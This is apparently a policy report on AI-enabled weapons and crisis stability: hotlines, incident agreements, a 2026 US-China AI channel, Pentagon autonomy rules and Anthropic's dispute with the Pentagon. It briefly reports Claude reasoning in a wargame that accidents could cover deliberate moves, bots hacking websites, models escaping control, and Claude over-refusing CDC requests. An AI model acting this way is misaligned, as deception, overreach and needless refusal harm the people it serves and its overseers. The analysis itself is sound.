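Even if a person approves every attack and catches 90% of the errors, the boats in the patrol-boat example still fire on the wrong vessel about once every ten days. Whether this leads to fighting depends on the last factor in the formula, the 5% chance that the other side responds with force. Confidence-building measures, such as hotlines, advance notices and codes of conduct, act mainly on that factor. They make a state's intentions clearer without limiting its weapons. If they cut the chance of a forceful response to 2.5%, the chance of at least one escalation in a 30-day standoff would fall from about 14% to about 7%.

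Agreed rules of behaviour help before an accident by reducing close encounters and making unusual conduct easier to notice. A hotline helps afterwards if the other side answers and has something believable to say.

### The Moscow–Washington hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a long letter from Nikita Khrushchev took about twelve hours to reach President Kennedy. Two days later, Khrushchev had his decision to withdraw the missiles read out on Radio Moscow, partly to save time. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. It used teleprinters rather than telephones because written messages give both sides time to think and are harder to mistranslate.

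The hotline's first serious use, in the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, sped up the delivery of both a reassurance and a threat. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, off the coast of Egypt, apparently by mistake. American carrier aircraft set off towards the war zone, where the Soviet Union was backing the Arab states. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were going only to investigate. Two days later Kosygin used it to threaten military action if Israel did not halt its advance into Syria, and Johnson moved the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast.

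Leaders are known to have used the Washington–Moscow hotline in only a handful of crises, and nobody can say what would have happened without it. The *Liberty* message is the best evidence that the hotline helps, because it explained a military movement the other side could easily have misread and arrived before anyone reacted.

### Incidents at sea

In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships shadowed, blocked and sometimes hit each other. The destroyer USS *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in May 1967, and a year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American carrier. The two navies negotiated the Incidents at Sea Agreement and signed it in Moscow in May 1972.

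The agreement bound both navies to the international rules for avoiding collisions. Ships watching the other side's vessels had to stay far enough away not to endanger them. Crews could not simulate attacks by pointing guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights at their bridges. Pilots could not simulate attacks on ships or perform aerobatics over them. Each side would normally give three to five days' notice of anything dangerous to shipping or aircraft. The agreement set no minimum distances and did not limit the number of ships or where they could go.

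Naval officers met every year to review the incidents, often with photographs, and kept the meetings out of the news. They continued to meet after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. The worst interruption came in 1985, when a dispute over a Soviet sentry's killing of an American officer in East Germany delayed the meeting by several months.

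American officials roughly estimated that serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year in the early 1980s. Captains decided what to report and neither navy published a full list, so the decline is more certain than its size.

### Better rules or better relations?

The navies signed the agreement at the summit that produced the first treaty limiting nuclear missiles, so warmer relations probably explain part of the early fall in incidents. But there were far fewer incidents in the early 1980s than in the late 1960s, even though relations were just as bad. The Soviet navy had also grown and sailed further from home, so it probably met American ships more often. This suggests that the agreement itself made a difference, although the collisions of 1967 may also have frightened the two navies into better habits.

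Experience with China is less encouraging. CNAS notes that the United States and China signed agreements on military encounters at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014, yet incidents continued. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met a month later, and the Pentagon then reported a sharp fall, which followed a change in the political relationship rather than in the agreements.

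The Soviet and Chinese cases differ in what each side wanted. The Soviet navy operated near other countries' coasts and valued the same freedom of movement as the Americans did. China objects to American surveillance flights off its coast, and dangerous intercepts are a way to discourage them. An incident agreement can prevent collisions that neither side wants, but it can't do much about harassment that one side finds useful. Despite its good record, the Soviet Union also resorted to harassment in 1988, when two of its warships deliberately bumped American ships sailing through waters it claimed in the Black Sea.

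Agreements can limit the damage even when they fail to prevent a clash. Indian and Chinese troops fought along their disputed border in 2020, despite a series of agreements meant to keep the peace there. In the worst fight, soldiers used clubs and stones and killed at least 24 people. CNAS points out that both sides generally avoided firearms, as agreements from 1996 and 2005 required, and that this probably kept the death toll down.

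### When China does not answer

In April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. For hours, Chinese officials did not return calls from the American ambassador in Beijing. In 2008, the two defence ministries agreed to set up a direct telephone link.

On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but China refused. Its defence ministry later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. China had already broken off several military dialogues in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore contact in November 2023, but UA.News' *US and China agree to develop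 crisis communication* reports that they have rarely used the channel since.

American officials say some of their Chinese counterparts compare crisis channels to seat belts that encourage a driver to speed. On this view, a hotline makes it safer for the United States to send ships and aircraft near China, so China gains by leaving the risk in place. The argument is self-serving but has some logic, and it resembles RAND's warning that reassuring an opponent may make it bolder.

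Contact has sometimes worked. In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared an attack, and General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, called his Chinese counterpart to say that none was coming. Neither country was under attack at the time and neither government had been publicly embarrassed, which probably made this call easier to accept than Austin's.

### The 2026 channel for AI incidents

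Xi Jinping and Donald Trump agreed to create a channel for AI incidents during Xi's state visit to the United States in September 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) covers the channel in one sentence, after another that sets up a regular AI dialogue on "risks and benefits". The White House also announced the channel, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The two armed forces separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

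Neither government has said publicly what would trigger a message. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count, and who would handle messages on each side. The Chinese side seems to see the same gaps. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, wrote that the countries still had to settle which events to report, how quickly, what information to share and what would happen if one side failed to report. Its examples are AI models that escape their developers' control, not weapons that misfire.

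The officials in charge come from the economic side of both governments. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first round in September, and the two countries prepared the next one through their trade talks, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. But if an armed drone boat sank a ship, the defence ministries would have to deal with it, and they have their own working group on crisis communication. The published texts do not make clear which channel should carry the first message, which could delay it by an hour in a crisis.

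The published agreement also leaves out companies, so it doesn't require them to report anything. OpenAI has acknowledged that its autonomous bots hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to the Straits Times. If bots like these broke into Chinese infrastructure, the proof that nobody had ordered an attack would be in the company's logs, and the US government could tell China only what the company had told it.

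The two countries held several meetings in November, with few visible results. Officers from the two armed forces held the fourth meeting of their working group in Washington on 2–3 November, and China's defence ministry said they had discussed how to avoid miscalculation, according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026). The American account in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) adds that they discussed "additional channels", but neither account reports that a memorandum was signed. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump promised "joint guardrails" on AI, but he did not say what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said the leaders wanted humans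 involved in military decisions, but he did not say how either side would explain an accident. The second round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, but it is unclear whether it took place, and no result seems to be public.

Chris McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China under Biden, expects little from the talks. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he recalls that in the only earlier round, in 2024, the United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats who complained about limits on chip exports. He adds that American–Soviet nuclear talks achieved nothing until the Cuban missile crisis frightened both sides, and that Chinese leaders have had no such experience. This is only the American account of the 2024 meeting. McGuire's doubts are also a stronger argument against limits on AI, which he thinks China would break, than against a hotline, which would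 require much less of China.

### Proposals for military AI

The most developed proposal is an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. CNAS argues that it would avoid the main problem of verification, because a rival that can't inspect a boat's software can still see how close the boat comes, whether it points a weapon and whether it gives way. The agreement could also require navies to give notice before sending autonomous craft into disputed waters, and could set up a hotline for incidents. In 2020 a Chinese officer, Senior Colonel Zhou Bo, called for measures of this kind to cover military AI.

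CNAS also suggests that a state could declare on its own that its autonomous craft will fire only if fired upon. If every navy did this and the software always recognised attacks correctly, no machine would shoot first. But a boat that mistook a flare for gunfire would open fire under the rule, and the other side's boat would then fire back under the same rule.

Paint, lights or radio signals could show that a craft is autonomous. A cutter's captain who knew that nobody was aboard would not waste time calling the bridge, and might suspect a fault sooner. However, a navy could mark a crewed boat as autonomous to blame the software for what the crew did, and CNAS warns that a signal that others trust but misunderstand could be worse than none. A rival that saw the marking would also know that it could sink the boat without killing anyone, and Lin-Greenberg's wargames suggest that this makes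 an attack more tempting.

States could give notice of military exercises. European states have done so since 1975, when they promised 21 days' warning of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. Colin Kahl, in his reply to Sisson, proposes notice of exercises with drone swarms and other AI-enabled systems, followed by an exchange of safety lessons. A swarm that takes off without warning looks much like the start of an attack. But notice reassures other states only if it is honest. In early 2022, Russia described its build-up around Ukraine as exercises before it invaded.

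Closing areas to autonomous weapons would directly reduce encounters. The most dangerous areas are also the hardest to agree on, because a government that keeps its boats out of disputed water may seem to be giving up its claim. CNAS thinks such limits are most realistic where both sides already accept that a dispute exists and have arrangements to keep their forces apart.

Kahl also proposes that the two countries share their principles for testing military AI and documents describing the process, but not the code. Better testing would give the rival better weapons, which is a real disadvantage in a war. But in a standoff, each navy is safer if the other's boats can tell a ferry from a warship.

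### One incident, hour by hour

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, says there are still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start a war. The hypothetical below, set in the disputed waters of the patrol-boat example, shows what a communication channel can do at each stage. At 2 a.m., an autonomous boat that has lost its radio link fires on a coastguard cutter and kills three people. The boat was set to protect itself, so nobody approved the shot. Four other boats from the same navy are nearby and still in contact with their base.

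A hotline cannot help in the first ten minutes. The 1972 rules assume that one ship can radio another, but when the cutter's crew calls the boat, nobody is aboard to answer. If the cutter has its own armed drones that return fire automatically, the two sides may exchange fire several more times before an officer on either side reaches a phone. Only rules set in advance, such as a minimum distance, could have helped at this stage.

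At 2.30, the cutter's government calls the boat's owner, whose duty officer does not know why the boat fired. He can say that nobody ordered the attack, that the other four boats are stopping, and that the fifth is not responding. He can also give the fifth boat's last position and tell the other side that it may sink it. This message is useful even without an explanation of the cause, but the officer must have authority to send it before a crisis begins. In May 2025, India's director-general of military operations did not speak to his Pakistani counterpart until hours after Pakistan first tried to reach him, possibly because his government was still deciding what he should say. If the duty officer has to wake a minister first, the other side may spend those hours preparing to retaliate.

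At 3 a.m., the other side's radar shows four boats turning for home. This is much better evidence of an accident than the phone call. Suppose the government under attack thinks an accident and a deliberate attack equally likely. If a state would always report an accident, and an attacker would falsely claim one four times in five, the claim raises the chance of an accident only from 50% to 56%. If a state would withdraw its boats nine times in ten after an accident but only once in ten after an attack, the withdrawal alone raises the chance to 90%. In a tense week, when the government might start by putting the chance of an accident at only 10%, the same withdrawal would raise it to 50%.

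By 5 a.m., videos of the burning cutter are online and the cabinet is meeting. Someone who sounds like the other side's foreign minister calls and threatens war. A similar hoax happened without AI in November 2008, two days after gunmen attacked Mumbai. A caller posing as India's foreign minister telephoned Pakistan's president, and Pakistan put its air force on alert. Voice cloning makes such hoaxes easier, so Kahl wants the United States and China to agree on ways to authenticate calls and texts, and to promise not to fake messages from each other.

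After an accident with an AI weapon, the government that owns it may want to announce its engineers' first theory about the fault. An early explanation that turns out to be false can do more harm than silence. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, American officials said the plane had been descending outside its air corridor. The navy's own investigation found that it had been climbing inside the corridor. The shooting was a mistake, but the false details made it look like a crime that the Americans were covering up.

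A day later, the engineers may still have no answer, particularly if the error is of a kind Sisson thinks nobody can identify. The owner then can't promise that the error won't happen again, but it can keep the boats in port and release their logs. Sun Chenghao, the Chinese expert who also replied to Sisson, wants crisis channels to include technical means of telling a failure from a hostile act. The logs would be the obvious evidence to use, although the owner may not be able to recover the log of the boat that fired.

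Silence after an accident does not always lead to disaster, at least in peacetime. India accidentally launched a missile into Pakistan in March 2022 and took two days to admit the mistake publicly. Pakistan complained about the delay but did not retaliate.

The owner might also be lying. If it meant to sink the cutter, its duty officer could send the same message at 2.30 and use the hotline to persuade the other side to hold its fire while troops landed on a disputed reef. The government under attack can watch for such a gain, or for boats that never turn back, but it may not see either until it is too late to respond. In Payne's nuclear tournament, Claude reasoned that an unexplained accident could provide cover for deliberate moves, and human planners can do the same. The excuse is most believable from a navy with unreliable boats. If they fire on the wrong vessel every ten days, a deliberate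 attack is almost impossible to distinguish from the mistakes. A navy whose boats had never misfired would struggle to explain a first misfire that coincided with its landing on the reef.

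## How far do armed forces' own rules restrain them?

A government can explain a misfire more convincingly if its weapons rarely misfire, which depends heavily on its armed forces' own rules for testing and approving them. National military innovation policy combines those rules with money and deadlines that push armed forces to field new technology quickly. For fiscal year 2027, the Trump administration requested $53.6 billion to expand drone production, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Pentagon's request for the same year cut the budget of its independent testing office by two-thirds.

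### Directive 3000.09 step by step

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), first issued in 2012. It covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must undergo realistic testing against an enemy who adapts. If they cannot finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, they must stop or ask for new instructions. Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

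Most autonomous weapons must also pass a senior review twice. The first review, before formal development, covers the design and the plans for testing it. The reviewers are the Pentagon's under secretaries for policy and research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest US officer. In the second review, before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research, and the reviewers check the test results. Tests must have measured reliability in realistic conditions, and engineers must have shown that they can reprogram the weapon quickly if it goes wrong. Someone must also monitor the surroundings and the data for changes that could cause failures. A later version with substantially different algorithms, targets or surroundings needs a new review.

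These checks would help in a standoff, but none of the criteria covers how a rival would interpret an attack. The directive defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against something commanders did not mean to target. An accurate strike on a radar would not count as one, even if the radar turned out to serve the enemy's nuclear warning system.

### What escapes the review

The exemptions could apply to the patrol boats in the earlier example. A weapon needs no senior review if an operator supervises it and it selects only "materiel" targets while defending a crewed ship, a base or a deployed uncrewed vessel. The Pentagon's usual definition of materiel includes ships, apparently whether or not anyone is aboard. An armed boat that automatically fires back at a coastguard cutter could therefore enter service without the review, though it would still need testing. The exemption requires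 that an operator can stop the attack, so a boat designed to keep firing after it loses its radio link should not qualify.

The directive does not cover Maven, because software that only advises is not a weapon. It also excludes cyber capabilities. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office in charge of the policy, said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) that other policies already governed them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system, which would presumably bring targeting software under the directive.

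In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review. The directive does not define urgent need or require the Pentagon to announce a waiver. It would still require the Pentagon to test the weapon and review its legality, but no senior official would have to confirm that the Pentagon had done so.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's best-known sentence requires designs that let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they apply force. The Arms Control Association noted in 2023 that the revised text, like the original, did not explain "appropriate levels", and Human Rights Watch (2023) called this a missed opportunity. American officials have defended the flexibility in Geneva, arguing that the right amount of judgement differs from one weapon and one battle to the next. Their argument is reasonable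 for a policy that covers both missile defences and attack drones, but the flexibility leaves reviewers with no standard that an outsider could check.

The requirement also applies to the design, so a commander may have the means to exercise judgement but no time to use them.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons allows weapons that select their own targets, and the phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in it. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made the same point about the 2012 version. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official saying in 2026 that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". That may be true of current practice, but the directive does not require it.

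Practice may be changing too. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, reports on an unpublished targeting manual that the US military approved in April 2026. The manual describes an expected shift from systems in which a human starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", but also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight.

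### The rewrite that has not appeared

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). It required the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and then review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but no new text seems to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version is apparently still in force.

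The memorandum calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for AI that is reliable and controllable, and it ordered standard testing methods by early October. It does not mention human judgement over the use of force, which is the directive's central idea.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, asked Hegseth how the Pentagon would keep a rushed rewrite of its autonomous weapons policy from weakening the safeguards. In his letter, which DefenseScoop obtained (*Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026), he warned that an adversary could deliberately trigger an incident by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon. A state that wanted to split the United States from an ally might try this. Horowitz is less worried because he trusts the armed forces to want weapons that work, but they have less incentive to prevent errors that harm a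 rival's fishing boats.

### Reasons to hurry

In January 2026, Hegseth issued an AI strategy to make the US military an "AI-first" force. According to Grantland and colleagues, it extends AI to battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Its strongest push is thus in an area that Directive 3000.09 does not cover. Liang writes that Hegseth's order to make suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models implied that the Pentagon would reconsider its earlier restraints.

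Defences against drones show how the pressure works. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises a memorandum on them that Hegseth signed on 28 September. Under it, lawyers should generally finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless something material has changed. An official who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a corrected version of follow-up guidance, dated 5 November, tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction".

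Delay is risky because unidentified drones have repeatedly flown over American bases, and months spent waiting for a jammer leave a base exposed. In its release, *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* (The St Kitts Nevis Observer), the department says that the September memorandum does not change the rules on using these systems or permit compromises on safety. Shooting down a drone is also one of the less provocative uses of a weapon.

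However, officials must always justify refusing a system, but they have to answer for wrongly approving an unsafe one only if it causes a visible accident. Suppose that happens one time in fifty. Careful officials would then lean towards approval even if nobody had told them to lower their standards. This habit would be more dangerous if it spread to weapons that attack ships.

On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memorandum that calls for initial operations by 1 October 2027 and a nominee for commander by 7 January. The command's approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" cheap uncrewed forces, and the published wording does not mention testing.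 The Army is creating a similar command and wants autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and other systems in the field by fiscal year 2028, according to *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Military Times, 2026).

### Who tests the weapons

Congress created the Pentagon's independent testing office in 1983 because the services had an incentive to approve their own weapons. In 2025 defence secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff by about half, to 46 people. The Senate's draft defence bill would give the office a large new task, checking that autonomous weapons work as expected against enemies that adapt, even though the office faces a much smaller budget.

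The same bill would also give a new robotics command its own authority over operational testing, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The people who need the weapons would then judge whether they are ready, which could help, since they would also suffer if the weapons failed. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that officials setting up Hegseth's version of the command wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which systems to expand. These are demanding tests of whether a drone hits its target, but they would show much less about whether it avoids attacking a ferry during a standoff, because competitions tend to reward hits.

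Even a well-funded tester would struggle to show that software is reliable in a crisis. In the patrol-boat example, the software classifies 10,000 contacts a day. If it handles 30,000 contacts, or three days' worth, without an error, its true error rate is probably below 1 in 10,000. Suppose that only 1 contact in 1,000 behaves as boats do in a crisis, by cutting across bows or firing warning shots. The boats would meet ten of these a day, so testing the software on 30,000 of them would take 3,000 days, or about eight years. Simulation can shorten this, and the directive calls for it wherever feasible, but simulated crews behave only in ways that the programmers thought of.

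### The bills in Congress

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June 2026. The draft would write the directive's senior review into law and require that people be able to intervene in or stop every covered system. According to Liang, it would also require records of how a weapon selected its targets and the collection of reports on failures and near misses. The draft would ban letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon, but it leaves out a separate proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting.

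The House version is shorter. It tells the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind, but leaves the details to the department. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate's had cleared only the committee. The final text was still unsettled in mid-November, when Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described its prospects as uncertain. Support in the bill for Hegseth's new command also looked weak in early December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. According to the Pentagon's memorandum, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not legislate.

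Congress encourages the Pentagon's use of new technology as well as restraining it. The Senate committee wants the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticises the "lagging pace" at which the Pentagon buys innovative equipment.

### Legal review of new weapons

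Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain, France, China and Russia are parties to the protocol. The United States, India and Pakistan are not, but the Pentagon has reviewed its weapons since the 1970s under its own policy.

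Lawyers first ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright. They then consider whether it causes needless suffering, and whether its users can aim it at military targets and limit its effects. For an AI weapon, they need test data to answer the last question, so a legal review is only as reliable as the testing. They also need to repeat the review when engineers change the software. Article 36 does not require states to publish their findings, and many parties have no known review procedure.

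A legal review does little to limit escalation because a lawful attack can still start a war. Military lawyers can also approve a weapon that their government later decides it doesn't want. In 1988, US Army lawyers concluded that using lasers against enemy soldiers' eyes would be lawful. In 1995, while governments were negotiating the international ban on blinding lasers, the Pentagon adopted a policy against them and cancelled one such weapon.

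### Britain, France and China

Britain says that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. Its 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement", which is about as open to interpretation as the American phrase, and the government has declined to adopt an official definition of autonomous weapons. A Ministry of Defence directive of November 2024 on dependable AI is broader than the American one, covering AI across defence, including software that only advises. It makes senior officers responsible for the use of AI. Britain is also trying to move quickly. Its 2025 defence review promised more than £1 billion for a network that links sensors to weapons, to be delivered in 2027. The ministry does not publish its weapon reviews, so outsiders can't tell how strictly it applies its rules.

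France distinguishes more sharply between the weapons it allows and those it rejects. In 2021 the defence ministry's ethics committee advised against fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted partly autonomous ones that operate within limits commanders set. Grantland and colleagues report plans to invest €2 billion in defence AI by 2030, and they see risks where France has not clearly specified standards for testing and oversight.

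China's public statements favour human control, but it has published no equivalent of Directive 3000.09. New regulations on testing military equipment took effect in 2022, and state media described them only in outline. Outsiders can see more of the hardware than of the rules. Grantland and colleagues describe work on AI that coordinates swarms of drones and robots, and a combat vehicle, unveiled by the state-owned firm Norinco, that runs on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They also cite a Brookings assessment that nobody can judge with high confidence how mature such systems are or whether China has fielded them. The Communist Party's insistence on controlling the army might make it wary of machines that act alone, or might make machines attractive because they follow commands.

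### Has a review ever stopped a weapon?

No public record shows that a review under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 has stopped, delayed or changed a weapon. In 2019, seven years after the policy began, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. Four years later the Pentagon would not discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The defence act for fiscal year 2025 requires the Pentagon to report to Congress on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, so legislators may know more than the public.

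The policy may still work despite the lack of cases. Developers may drop a risky idea or add a human operator because they expect a hard review, and such decisions leave no trace. But a developer can just as easily avoid the review by designing a weapon to fit an exemption. In some cases this would make the weapon safer, because most exemptions require a human to supervise the weapon or select the target.

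The British air force's Brimstone missile is clearer evidence that an internal rule can change a weapon. It originally used radar to find armoured vehicles by itself after launch. Rules of engagement in Afghanistan required a person to identify the target, so in 2008 the air force introduced a version with a laser seeker that follows a spot a person has marked. Britain was fighting insurgents there and could wait for a pilot's decision. Ukraine, which is fighting for its survival, has reportedly used the radar mode against Russian vehicles.

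### What the rules would do in a crisis

Armed forces can adopt testing and approval rules without a rival's agreement. If better testing cut the patrol boats' error rate from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 10,000, the chance of an escalation during a 30-day standoff would fall from about 53% to about 14%, with the same reviewers and the same rival.

A waiver could reverse that gain. If a navy had new software that was faster but poorly tested, a standoff would create the kind of urgent need that waivers exist for, and one official could grant a waiver in a day. A commander whose old software was known to work might sensibly refuse the upgrade, but one whose fleet seemed about to lose might accept it. Writing the review into law, as the Senate committee proposes, would help only if the law also limited waivers.

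Rivals also can't see the checks. They can read that the Pentagon wants an "AI-first" force and a command for autonomous warfare, but not whether reviewers have sent a weapon back for more tests. Americans judge China with a similarly limited view. Trump's June memorandum asserts that competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", and Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that policy had to take account of what adversaries were doing. If each government assumes the other has few rules, both have a reason to loosen their own. Publishing the number of weapons reviewed, rejected and waived each year would reveal few secrets and might weaken that assumption. Rivals would have to take the figures on trust, but a government that reported rejecting several weapons would be more believable than one that reported none.

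## Can AI companies limit how armed forces use their products?

AI companies could in principle hold armed forces to limits that commanders would abandon in a crisis. A condition in a supplier's contract lasts until the supplier agrees to drop it, whereas a single official can waive the Pentagon's review of an autonomous weapon. Companies have this opportunity because armed forces now buy general-purpose models from a few firms, which developed them mainly for civilian customers. Anthropic, for example, could afford to lose its July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon, which was worth up to $200 million over two years.

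### What a supplier can control

The simplest limit is a usage policy, in which the customer promises not to use a model for certain purposes. A supplier can enforce the promise only if it can see what the customer does. The Pentagon runs Claude Gov, Anthropic's model for national-security work, on systems that Anthropic cannot access. In the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, and cannot alter or shut down a model after delivery, so the company would probably learn of a forbidden use from the press, if at all.

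A company can also train a model to refuse certain requests. Anthropic, for example, has trained Claude not to help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and this limit stays with the model wherever the customer installs it. But a model has only the information its users and sensors provide, so it may not be able to distinguish an exercise from a real attack. Models also refuse legitimate requests by mistake. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

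Filters that check each request are easier to adjust, but a supplier needs access to the system to run them. Claude Gov's filter scores prompts for risk but can't block them, and Anthropic doesn't receive the scores.

Finally, a company can refuse to sell. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. China's armed forces can still use Chinese models such as DeepSeek's.

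### How a government can get around the limits

A government's easiest response to a company's limits is to buy from another firm. It can also install an open-weight model, a trained network that its developer has published for anyone to download and cannot take back. A large customer can insist on its own terms, as Hegseth did in January 2026 when he ordered that every Pentagon AI contract allow "any lawful use".

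The United States has two stronger tools. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies give priority to national defence orders, although it is unclear whether the act could force a company to retrain a model. Other laws let the Pentagon exclude a supplier as a "supply-chain risk" and stop contractors from using its products in their defence work. Congress wrote those laws mainly to guard against sabotage, and until 2026 the government had apparently never used the label against an American company.

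### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. With these terms in place, the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance. In autumn 2025, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, and officials demanded that Anthropic drop all its restrictions. The company gave up most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

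Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended them on different grounds. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He noted that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He wrote that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but objected that today's models are not reliable enough to run them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability, but it had not accepted.

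The Pentagon said it had no plans to use Claude for either purpose, but it would accept no limits beyond those in law. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research, also thought Anthropic wanted a say in operations. He said the company's leaders had stated in December 2025 that officials would have to call in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

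On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act. Amodei observed that one threat treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential. He refused on 26 February. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's complaint that the Pentagon's latest wording "made virtually no progress" on either restriction.

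The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. This threatened Anthropic far more than losing the contract did. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted the company with questions, and it estimated that it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

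### One dispute, two rulings

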